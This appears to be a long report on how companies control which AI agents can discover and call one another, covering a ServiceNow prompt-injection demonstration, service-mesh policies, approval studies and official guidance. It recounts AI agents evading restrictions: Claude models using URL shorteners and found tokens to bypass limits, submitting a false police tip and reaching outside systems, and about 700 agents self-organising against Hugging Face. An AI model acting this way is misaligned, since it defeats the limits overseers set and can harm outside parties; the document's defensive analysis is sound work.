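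- Monitor what agents do, and look for actions that don't fit the original task.

AppOmni sells a product for the last of these, and Costello's warning that companies which have not examined their settings are "likely already at risk" also serves as advertising. The other three changes need no extra product. Dividing ten agents into two teams of five cuts the possible calls from 90 to 40. But which agents share a team matters more than how many do, since Costello's attack needed only two agents on the same team.

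A fixed call graph with no arrow from the ticket reader to the record keeper would also have stopped the attack. But a help desk may well want that arrow, for instance so the ticket reader can have a category added to each ticket. The planted instructions could then travel along an approved route, as the fraudulent bank details did in the purchasing company. Narrower authority would stop the attack in that case too. If the administrator's request had carried permission only to read one ticket and set its category, the record keeper could not have opened the confidential ticket, no matter which agent called the record keeper.

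The ServiceNow case was a researcher's demonstration, and AppOmni does not report that anyone has stolen data this way. Every agent in it belonged to the same customer and ran on the same product, so the case concerns team-limited discovery and provides no direct evidence about open discovery. AppOmni also does not say how many attempts failed or what share of customers have the risky settings. The demonstration does show that reviewing every agent individually is not enough, because both agents were the vendor's own and each worked as designed.

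### When agents work around restrictions

Incidents at Anthropic suggest that a company could not reliably avoid such trouble by giving its agents written instructions not to contact unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in their web-fetching tool.

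The best-known case shows how hard it is to write a complete list of prohibitions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general, so the model broke no explicit rule when it sent an invented tip through a police page about an unsolved murder, though no reasonable person writing those rules would have allowed it. A spam flag kept the tip from going any further.

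In another case, the limit seems to have been clear. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task and should stop. In the purchasing company, A can't finish its task whenever it needs a customs specialist and has no permission to call one.

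In two further cases, an agent's actions resembled bypassing a call graph. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 found valid access tokens in the configuration of a local government's property map and used them to query the underlying server directly. In a statistics project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. Similarly, if a login for P were in a file that A could read, A might be able to make a payment even without an arrow from A to P.

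The URL shorteners show that an enforced limit can also be incomplete. If the company lets C visit only approved catalogue sites, but its gateway checks just the first address in each request, a shortened link on an approved domain could take C to any site. To prevent this, the gateway would have to follow the link and check its final destination.

Anthropic's response relied largely on enforcement. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, but according to Bot Mutiny, the company acknowledged that this training is not yet enough on its own. When Anthropic tested its new safeguards, they blocked every case in the report, but this was a fairly easy test because Anthropic already knew those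 cases. A model may find a different workaround next time.

None of these cases shows an agent recruiting others, and neither do the four more serious incidents that Anthropic reported in September, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. This is weak evidence against a general tendency to recruit, because Claude was working on a security exercise and may have had no other agents to recruit.

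The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, the case METR investigated, organised themselves. 钛媒体's *700个Agent串联起来，成立了一家“地下公司”* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, puts their number at about 700 and describes them forming groups, handing out work and sharing what they had learned. In its account, this began on 8 July with a message that one agent left in an internal software repository. If so, the agents could find one another without a registry or Agent Cards, as long as they could all read and write in the same place. A company with a strict call graph should therefore also control which agents can write to shared files, tickets and code, since an agent can use a note in any of these to ask others for help.

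### How often harm occurs

People publish case reports when something went wrong or could have. A security firm has little reason to write about a product that withstood its attacks, and a company that loses money through an agent may prefer not to disclose it. The reports can prove that a failure is possible and often explain how it happens, but they can't establish how frequent it is because they leave out the uneventful cases.

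Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is a rare exception because it includes the number of records searched. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, all from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, found three incidents. A fourth turned up among transcripts that the scan had overlooked. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to read more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

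The incident rate depends almost entirely on which transcripts count as opportunities. Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model little chance to reach an outside system, so the lower rate would badly understate the risk for an agent with constant internet access. The higher rate comes from tests in which Claude was supposed to attack computers, so it may overstate the risk for an agent that buys valves. All four incidents also came from exercises built by one outside partner, with the same kind of setup mistake, so they are hardly independent.

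Detection takes time as well. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, even though the model was running in Anthropic's own evaluation. A client of an outside customs agent sees far less of what the agent does. A marketplace that has been open for three months could report no known fraud and still have a good deal that has not yet been detected.

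Harm from restrictions is even less visible. If A leaves the foreign order open because it isn't allowed to call a customs agent, the company might lose a day's production waiting for the valve. Nobody writes an incident report about that, so published cases may make open discovery look worse than it is compared with a fixed list.

A marketplace could make the comparison possible by publishing the number of jobs between unrelated owners, the money involved, and the refunds, disputes and confirmed frauds, leaving out jobs too recent for problems to have emerged. The record would need to cover many jobs, because even 1,000 independent jobs without a fraud would be compatible with a true fraud rate of about 0.3%. If each fraud cost the purchasing company €400, the average loss at that rate would be at most €1.20 per job, which many companies would accept. If one fraud could cost €400,000 because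 A had passed on the wrong login, the average loss could be as high as €1,200 per job.

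## What service meshes do and how far the practice carries over

Long before they had agents, software companies had to decide which programs could call which others. A large website usually runs as hundreds or thousands of small programs, called microservices, that call one another over a network. One might show product pages while another checks whether an item is in stock.

A platform such as Kubernetes starts these services, adds copies when demand rises and moves them between machines. Their addresses change too often to track by hand, so a service looks up another by name and the platform supplies the current address. These companies use a separate policy to decide whether it may then make the call, so they already treat discovery and invocation as different permissions.

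Service meshes do a narrower kind of discovery than A needs, though. A developer has already decided that the product page needs the stock service, so the platform only has to locate it, whereas A has to find out which agent can classify a valve.

A service mesh enforces the policy by placing a small program called a proxy next to every service, routing the service's traffic through it, and sending each proxy its rules from a central controller. *Attribute-based Access Control for Microservices-based Applications Using a Service Mesh* (Chandramouli, Butcher and Chetal, 2021), guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from "zero trust", which means that no service is trusted just because it is on the company's network or belongs to the company. It also requires that no request can bypass the proxies, that services cannot alter them, and that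 people can test them. This suits agents well, because a proxy applies its rules no matter what a planted email has caused a model to do.

### One call from O to P

Suppose the purchasing company runs each of its five agents as a separate program on Kubernetes with Istio, a popular service mesh. Istio's *Security* describes what would happen when O asks P to make a payment.

O needs an identity before it can make calls. When O starts, a helper program beside it creates a secret key and requests a certificate from the mesh's certificate authority. The authority checks O's credentials and signs a certificate with O's name on it. The name follows SPIFFE, a standard for naming running software. It combines the company's domain, the group of services O belongs to (its namespace) and the account O runs under. O keeps this name when the platform moves it to another machine. According to Chandramouli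 and colleagues, the mesh replaces such certificates every hour or every few hours, so a thief could not use a stolen one for long.

When O sends its request, Istio redirects the request to O's proxy. That proxy contacts P's proxy, and the two exchange certificates so that each can verify the other. O's proxy also checks that the account named on the certificate it receives is allowed to run P. Without this check, an attacker who controlled another service in the company and diverted O's traffic could present that service's genuine certificate and receive the payment details.

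P's proxy now knows that the caller is O, and compares the request with P's policy. In plain words, the policy might be:

- Allow O to submit a payment request to P, if the request carries a valid credential for a member of the purchasing staff.
- Refuse everything else.

If the request fits, the proxy passes it to P. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend logging every request so that staff can later look up when O called P and whether the proxy allowed it. They also recommend that every request carry the credentials of the person it serves. This partly addresses the confused deputy problem, because P's proxy can identify the person O is calling for. The company has to require these credentials in the policy, since Istio otherwise accepts requests without them.

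Nobody has to write the policy's second line, because once a service has at least one policy that allows something, Istio refuses any request that no policy allows. But a service with no policy accepts every request. If the company wrote a policy for P and forgot to write one for O, M could send O an order, and O could pass it to P in a call that P's policy allows.

A default policy for the whole system would prevent this if it were strict enough. The default that Chandramouli and colleagues recommend lets services in the same namespace call one another. The five purchasing agents might well share a namespace, in which case all 20 calls would be allowed. The guidance describes rules for individual services as the ideal, and the purchasing company needs them. An Istio administrator can set a stricter default by applying an "allow" policy with no rules to the entire mesh. The mesh then refuses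 every call until someone adds a rule that allows it.

### What happens when M tries

Now suppose a planted email tells M to pay €4,000 to a new account immediately, and M's model obeys. M can look up P's address because the platform's directory lists addresses regardless of who may call whom. The two proxies exchange certificates successfully, since both certificates are genuine. P's proxy then reads M's name, finds no rule that allows M to call P, and refuses the request. P never receives the request, so the text in it cannot influence P's model. Claiming to be O in the request would not help M, because the proxy takes the caller's name from the certificate.

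M has no legitimate reason to call P, so even one refused call in the log deserves a look.

M might also send P an unencrypted request with no certificate. By default, Istio's proxies accept such requests so that companies can move their services into the mesh gradually. P's policy would still refuse this one, because nothing in the request proves O sent it. A policy whose only rule was to refuse M could fail, because nothing would identify M as the sender. For any policy that names callers, Istio strongly recommends strict mode, which accepts only encrypted requests with certificates.

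### Call graphs at Alibaba and Meta

Large companies' call graphs show how much freedom software needs in practice. *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses 97 billion calls made between services at the Chinese company Alibaba over 14 days in 2022. It compares the results with figures for Meta from *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023).

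| | Alibaba | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 64,751 | about 18,500 |
| Running copies of those services | 1.9 million | 12 million |
| Share of possible links in use | about 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Median number of callers, for services that have any | 2 | 4 |
| Median number of services called, for services that call any | 4 | 4 |
| Most callers of a single service | 13,030 | 14,084 |

Alibaba's services used 543,948 of 4.2 billion possible links, or about one in 7,700, and 39% of the services never called another. These figures count only calls that happened, and the companies' policies may have allowed many more. Alibaba's published records also have gaps. Still, two very large businesses evidently use only a tiny fraction of the possible links between their services.

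A sparse graph can still support varied behaviour, so approving its links in advance does not mean approving every combination of calls they allow. Alibaba's links combined into almost 80 million different sets of calls. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) found that Alibaba services had an average of more than 45 different call patterns each, in proportions that shifted over time.

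The graphs also change. Winchester and colleagues could track the arrival and retirement of about 28,000 services, and counted 64 new and 157 retired in the 14 days. If each new service had the median number of callers and called services, the 64 would have added 384 links, or about 27 a day. A call graph under human control can therefore grow daily. The purchasing company could add a customs agent in the same way, which differs from open discovery because a person would add it.

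### Mistakes in the rules

The people who write such rules often get them wrong. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source applications that six organisations had packaged for Kubernetes, and found 634 network misconfigurations across 259 of them. One of the most common was having no network policy, a setting that limits which programs can connect at all. Without one, Kubernetes lets every program in a cluster (the group of machines it manages) connect to every other.

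If M can open a direct connection to P that bypasses the proxies, the mesh never applies P's policy. The company needs a network policy underneath the mesh to block such connections.

Two of the errors resemble problems that people worry about with agents. In Concourse, a tool for building and testing software, any program in the cluster could send commands to the machines that run the builds and tests, and the researchers used this to run software of their choice on those machines. In Thanos, a monitoring system, two components shared a label. Kubernetes delivers requests to whatever carries the right label, so an attacker inside one component could receive requests meant for the other. A search for an agent labelled "customs" carries the same risk if the wrong agent can obtain the label.

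The figure of 259 out of 287 probably makes the practice look worse than it is, because many of the applications were templates whose publishers expect users to add their own security rules. Every application packaged for sharing or for production had at least one error, compared with 39% of those built for internal use. Network policies helped, but in 18 of the 101 applications that had them, a misconfigured opening stayed reachable with the policies switched on.

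People also have more trouble with permissions than with other settings. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorted 2,613 questions about configuration errors from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and access and privileges were the largest group, at 23.8%. That figure measures how often people ask about permissions, not how often their rules are wrong.

### Rules generated from code

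Software can write many of these rules. *Automatic Policy Generation for Inter-Service Access Control of Microservices* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called AutoArmor. It reads a service's source code, finds each place where the service sends a request, and writes a rule that allows that request. It found all 755 requests in five open-source applications with 48 services, taking about a minute per service.

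The researchers then tried 3,038 forbidden requests in three of the applications. AutoArmor's rules blocked all of them and none of the normal requests. They defined a forbidden request as one that the code did not contain, so the test mostly confirms that the rules matched the code.

Li and colleagues treat any request that is not in a service's code as a sign that an attacker has taken over the service. This check is enough for ordinary services, which do only what their programmers wrote. An agent's code, however, typically contains a loop that sends text to a model and carries out whatever call the model chooses. A tool that reads this code can list the calls available to the agent but cannot tell which ones a particular task requires. An agent that makes an unexpected call may also be working as its programmers intended.

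AutoArmor's only failures were four of the 755 requests, whose destinations it could not determine. All four were in a service that fetched whatever addresses it received in incoming requests. An agent with open discovery always behaves like that service, because it takes addresses from the cards it finds.

*Log2Policy* generates rules from records of past calls instead of code, so it doesn't need the source, and an agent's calls can be logged like any others. But the log will include calls the agent should not have made and leave out legitimate ones that happen rarely. Even at Alibaba, where programmers wrote the services, a short log could miss most of a service's callers. Over the 14 days, one service had the 26th-highest number of callers, but in an average minute it ranked only 4,809th.

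### Red Hat's design for agents

The software company Red Hat is adapting these methods to agents. Its post *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes work on Kagenti, an open-source program that manages agents on Kubernetes. The work addresses what the post calls the business card problem. Any program in a cluster can publish an Agent Card that says it processes payments, just as anyone can print a business card that says "doctor".

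| Step | Already built | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the card to the running software | Only software running under the expected account may serve a given card | Proof that the card came out of a trusted build process |
| Sign the card | The software signs its card with its own SPIFFE certificate, and Kagenti verifies the signature | No further step announced |
| Enforce who may call | Optional isolation of agents whose cards fail verification | Mesh rules that name the callers each agent accepts |

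The binding protects against an attack that ordinary signatures don't prevent. Suppose an attacker copies P's card and serves it from a program running under a different account. That program can get a genuine certificate, but only in its own name. When Kagenti compares the name on the certificate that signed the card with the account expected for P, the two don't match. In strict mode, Kagenti marks the card as untrusted and can cut the program off from other agents. In audit mode, which lets companies introduce the system gradually, it only records a warning and continues to trust the card.

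The planned proof of origin addresses a different attack, in which someone breaks into the company's build process and inserts an altered card into the real P. The binding would still hold because the software and its account are genuine. Red Hat is exploring Sigstore, which signs software as it is built, so that a verifier could also check which process produced the card.

The part that matters most to the purchasing company, the mesh rules that would enforce a call graph, is planned but not yet built. At present, any agent with a verified card gets a permissive network policy. M's card would pass verification as easily as O's, so the existing parts keep impostors out but would not stop M from calling P. The work is also not part of a supported product, and Red Hat reports no tests of it against attackers.

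A verified identity, like a signed card, does little to help predict what the agent will do. The SPIFFE name identifies an account, so it stays the same if a developer gives P a different model. An ordinary service can also change while keeping its name, but a new model can alter an agent's behaviour without any change to the code that engineers normally review.

### Rules for agents that nobody has named

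A policy that names O as P's only caller reproduces a fixed call graph, but a mesh can also enforce scoped discovery. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend rules based on attributes of the caller and the service it calls. The company could allow A to call any agent with the attribute "reviewed for customs work". Once a reviewer gave a new agent that attribute, A could call it without anyone writing another rule. This is a reviewed registry with enforcement, and it is only as good as the control over who can assign attributes, as the shared label in Thanos shows.

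The customs agent X raises a further difficulty because it is outside the company. Istio applies its authorisation policies at the receiving end, where the company has no proxy. The company would have to check A's calls to X at an outgoing gateway, which the NIST guidance includes in its design. The gateway would also need a way to verify X, whose certificate does not come from the company's own certificate authority.

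Several proposals would use the Domain Name System for this. Seethiraju and colleagues describe one called DNS-AID, in which an agent's name is a domain name that also indicates its abilities. The domain's owner publishes and signs records that give the agent's address and identify the certificate it must present. A's software can then check that the machine it has reached holds that certificate. Another proposal, the Agent Name Service, also starts from domain names but adds a separate registry, so the caller must make more lookups.

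*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hierarchy in which a root organisation keeps a list of trusted registries. A registry checks that an applicant controls the identity it claims, such as a domain, then adds the registry's own suffix to the agent's name so that others can see who admitted it. If a registry proved dishonest, the root could announce that the registry was no longer trusted. Agents would use certificates from a private authority within their own organisation and from a public authority outside it. Callers with more at stake could also check a public log of registrations, which would reveal unannounced changes.

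The prototype answered searches in 25 milliseconds on average and handled more than 29,000 a second. However, the tests did not include a dishonest registry, which is a harder problem than speed. The design would also give the root organisation a lot of power, since it could in effect remove every agent in a registry from the directory.

Such systems would let A confirm that today's X is the one it used last week, which makes contracts and reputations more meaningful. They would also let the company write a rule for an outside agent it has already chosen. Refusal by default would still exclude an unfamiliar agent with a valid certificate, unless a rule was broad enough to let it in.

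### How agents differ from services

Istio's rules can be specific because services have narrow interfaces. A rule can let one service read product information from another but not change it, because the proxy can distinguish the two operations. A2A, however, sends every task as a message. P's proxy can detect that O sent P a message, but an ordinary mesh rule cannot determine whether the text is a request for a payment, a list of bank accounts or a change to the spending limit.

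The rule that O may call P "only for payment requests" is therefore enforceable only if P offers payment as a separate operation with fixed fields. P might not need a language model. The company would benefit from making any agent that handles money or records more like an ordinary service, and keeping free text for agents that can do less damage.

Mesh rules also apply to one call at a time. Putra, Bajaber and colleagues (2026), in *eMicro*, give the example of a photo-sharing site whose web server may fetch login tokens for its own use, but an outside attacker tricks it into fetching them for the attacker. Both requests go from the same server to the same token store, so a rule about that link must allow both or neither. Their system attaches a short label representing the path so far to each request, and can refuse a request because of where the chain began. It blocked every attack in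 their tests and added less than ten microseconds per request.

In the purchasing company, such a rule could refuse any payment whose chain of requests began with M. It would not stop the fraud in which M passes on a supplier's "new" bank account in a reply to A, because M is not in the chain that leads to the payment. That chain runs as it should, from the member of staff who asked for the payment through A and O.

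Rules that compare values do better here. In *SafeNom*, Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu (2026) built a monitor for service meshes that can require a value in one call to equal, or differ from, a value in another. In their example, a login system sends a user a one-time code, and the code that comes back must match the one sent and differ from the user's password. The monitor reads only the traffic between services, so it would not need any information about an agent's model. It added a few milliseconds of delay.

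The purchasing company could use such a rule to require that the account in a payment match the one in its supplier records, provided M's messages cannot change those records. But the comparison requires exact values in known places, so the monitor would have nothing reliable to compare if O described the account in a sentence. An equality check also cannot establish that O ordered the right valve.

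A mesh handles only traffic between separate programs. Many developers run a team of agents inside one program, so messages between those agents never cross the network or reach a proxy. If the five purchasing agents ran that way, the mesh would treat them as a single service with one name, and M would have whatever access P had. Similarly, a subagent that A starts inside its own program would call other agents under A's name. For a mesh to be useful, the company has to run agents with different permissions as separate programs, and its platform has to give each subagent its own name and permissions.

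With that done, workload identity and refusal by default carry over to agents almost unchanged. They are worth adopting even in a company that trusts its models, because they also limit the damage from a stolen login or a programming error. The log carries over too, but it needs to record more. After the bank-account fraud, an ordinary mesh log would show a valid certificate, a permitted caller and a genuine staff credential, with nothing to suggest a problem. To find out what went wrong, the company would also need the staff member's original request, the messages that A read before it called O, and the version of the model that read them.

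Even a complete log helps only after the payment has been made. The mesh can confirm that O called P, but to judge beforehand whether the payment is the intended one, someone has to compare it with what the staff member asked for.

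## Who approves, and how well approval works

Someone at the company has to decide which calls the mesh allows, and sometimes whether a particular payment should go ahead. This is a small job with five agents, but with 40, each could call 39 others, making 1,560 possible calls. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 130 hours, and a forty-first agent would add 80 more calls.

If the system refuses calls by default, people only have to review the links that someone requests. If each agent needs to call four others, like the median service at Alibaba and Meta, there would be 160 links to review, which would take about 13 hours.

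Grouping agents reduces the work further. Suppose the 40 agents fall into five roles of eight, such as mail readers, order drafters and payers. A reviewer then needs 25 decisions to settle which roles may call which, including calls within a role. But one decision to let drafters call payers opens 64 links, even if each drafter needs only one payer. A drafter that orders stationery could then call the agent that pays foreign suppliers. Whoever assigns a new agent to a role also gives it all of that role's calls without reviewing them.

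The table assumes that each of the 40 agents makes 50 calls a day.

| What people approve | Number of decisions | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 40 | Whom it calls and what it asks for |
| Each requested link | About 160 | What a given call asks for |
| Each pair of roles | 25 | Which members of the roles need the link |
| Each call | 2,000 a day | What several calls add up to |
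| Each class of action, such as spending or deleting | A handful of rules | Whether a given action fits the task |

Approving every call looks like the strictest option, but only if the people doing it pay attention.

### Whether people catch bad requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

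Anthropic tested whether people refuse requests they should refuse. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

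The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee whose mistake could delete a company's database. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its automated check. More careful reviewers would probably catch more dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the automated check.

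Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% that the check stopped alone. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. That is a smaller share than they caught of all the commands, so a company can't assume that a second reviewer's mistakes will be independent of the first's.

Many users avoid approval requests. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

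*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this behaviour to harm. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of these, and the request gave them too little information in 31 (some reports fall in both groups). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

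Repeated approval may also come from pressure to finish the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the design. Approving a new customs agent is like approving a plan, because it happens occasionally and affects much of the work that follows. An experiment would still have to test whether people can recognise a bad agent when they review one.

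### What an approval request should contain

"Allow A to call X?" is as uninformative as the request to run setup.py. The purchasing manager needs to know which documents A will send, what X may do with the company's authority, and when that authority expires. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating the user's intent, tying the approval to the exact action, showing the action's combined effect with other actions, and making the claims in the request checkable.

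Where possible, the company's own software should write the approval request, rather than A. OWASP (2025), the security organisation behind widely used lists of software risks, warns that polished explanations from agents have misled people into approving harmful actions. A might unknowingly repeat a false claim from X's card, and the manager would then take X's advertising as advice from A.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution in the automated check. The model that reviews actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In an early test, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger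 but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Delegation makes it harder to judge what the user has consented to. A subagent receives its instructions from the orchestrator, so a check that covers only the subagent's conversation would treat those instructions as the user's. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the orchestrator hands it over, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, a second check reviews everything it did and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

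The company could run the first check on a task for an outside agent but not the second, because A2A hides what X did to produce its answer. An automated check that works well for subagents would therefore give less protection when A recruits an outside agent.

### Rules for whole classes of action

People could also decide in advance what to allow, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went too far, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

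One group approved every action. A second saw only the actions that an automated check had passed to them, which included all seven bad ones. A third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Requests per person | Bad actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
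| Automated check first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules blocked the fewest bad actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two thirds of the bad actions they saw, compared with 40% for the group that reviewed every action by hand.

Part of that gap exists because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer requests. That can't explain the lower blocking rate, which also counts the actions their rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, but the experiment didn't test for that. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

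A company would have the same problem if its agents had to ask before calling any unfamiliar agent. If A often needed new specialists, the purchasing manager would get a stream of requests and would soon be approving them without reading them closely. The company could avoid these requests by setting a rule in advance, such as "never call an agent outside the registry" or "send a part number to any agent, but no documents or logins".

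Approving each of 2,000 calls a day would take a reviewer almost four and a half hours at about eight seconds per call, the pace of Yan's first group. Within the first ten minutes, the reviewer would pass the point at which Anthropic's testers caught 5% of dangerous commands.

### Official and professional guidance

The strictest official advice comes from six national cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they tell organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. They also recommend a trusted registry of outside components, including other agents. Following this advice would rule out open discovery but still allow agents to search a reviewed registry while they work.

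The agencies treat delegation separately, and say agents should not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. They say people should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The payment agent P's work would probably not qualify, even inside a fixed call graph.

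Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is more flexible and lets agents recruit other agents within limits. It advises organisations to consider an agent's access to external systems, and whether an outside party operates the agent, when deciding how much freedom to allow. It also warns that testing is harder when agents cross organisational boundaries, and that agents can multiply without central management, which it calls "agent sprawl". The January version's technical controls included restricting agents to approved services, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*.

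IMDA accepts that people can't watch every step at scale. It recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regular audits to check that approvers are still paying attention. The audits can track how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves 300 requests in a row at two seconds each is probably not reading them. A company could also insert a request it knows to be bad, as Anthropic's experiment did.

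In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos decides how much human involvement each internal IT request needs by considering how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review is realistic. An agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. People handle the remaining 10%, including changes to permissions. By those criteria, changes to the call graph would belong in the last group.

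OWASP accepts discovery under certain conditions in its list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. Microsoft summarises one entry as covering outside agents, registries and update channels that have been tampered with, and another as covering forged or intercepted messages between agents. The suggested remedies for the second risk include authenticated discovery, according to *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido. Like a signed card, authentication would establish only who X is.

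NIST has not settled the question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies can identify agents and control their access. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. They ask how a company can give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do, a difficulty that recruitment creates.

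Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a summary of the comments, and NIST is still collecting more. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use instead of "AI". NIST also plans security controls for multi-agent systems, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* includes no draft of them yet.

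### What major platforms do by default

Default settings probably affect more companies than guidance does, because many customers never change them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agent products ask for approval. The entries below for Claude Code and ServiceNow come from the products' documentation and the research already described.

| Product | What happens unless the user changes it, or the main form of approval |
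|---|---|
| Claude Code, most subscriptions | An automated check reviews actions; after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user approves them |
| Claude Code, runs with nobody present | The software denies any action that needs approval unless a rule allows it |
| Codex and Gemini CLI | The user approves a specific extension of what the agent may reach |
| Devin | The user approves a plan, and later the proposed code change |
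| ChatGPT Actions and Manus | The user allows or denies a request |
| ServiceNow's Now Assist | Agents on the same team can find and call one another |

Claude Code's automated check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. It covers starting subagents and using outside tools as well as running commands. It remained optional for Claude Enterprise customers at that point so that administrators could review the change.

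Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a setting for unattended runs that suits agents that call other agents overnight. If nobody has written a rule allowing the call, it fails, and a person can deal with it in the morning. The company loses a few hours, but no unknown agent has changed anything in its accounts.

Most of these products ask users to approve actions, so a user could approve a call to another agent without deciding separately about discovery. ServiceNow comes closer to what a company needs, with an access list for each agent. But AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* notes that the list determines who can "discover or invoke" the agent. A company may want to let someone discover an agent without letting them invoke it.

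### Who controls the registry

Reviewed registries give power to whoever reviews the entries. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues, "Whoever controls discovery controls which agents can be seen." In 2026 it met with 25 senior people from cloud providers, domain registrars, governments and standards bodies, and afterwards warned that the market was moving towards private directories that could shut out open alternatives.

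Suppose most companies use the directory that comes with their cloud provider, and the provider sells its own customs agent and lists it first. A small firm with a better agent may wait months for a review or never get one. Until it is admitted, it can't build the record of accepted declarations that would persuade a reviewer to admit it. Even fair reviews favour large suppliers if each registry runs its own. If 50 registries each charged applicants €500 for a test, a newcomer would pay €25,000 before its first job.

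This objection is much stronger against a platform's list than against a single company's. If the purchasing company approves only two customs agents, the others can still sell to everyone else. Unapproved agents are shut out of the market only when thousands of companies rely on the same reviewer or copy the same list without checking it.

Open directories have the same problem, because they also have to rank agents and exclude some. If a search returns 10,000 customs agents, A will read perhaps the first ten. In the *Toolflation* market, list order decided who got the work once the descriptions looked alike. Pautsch and colleagues add that measures of popularity for packages in npm, the main registry of JavaScript software, are inconsistent with each other. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, popularity correlates with good documentation, which isn't the same as good performance.

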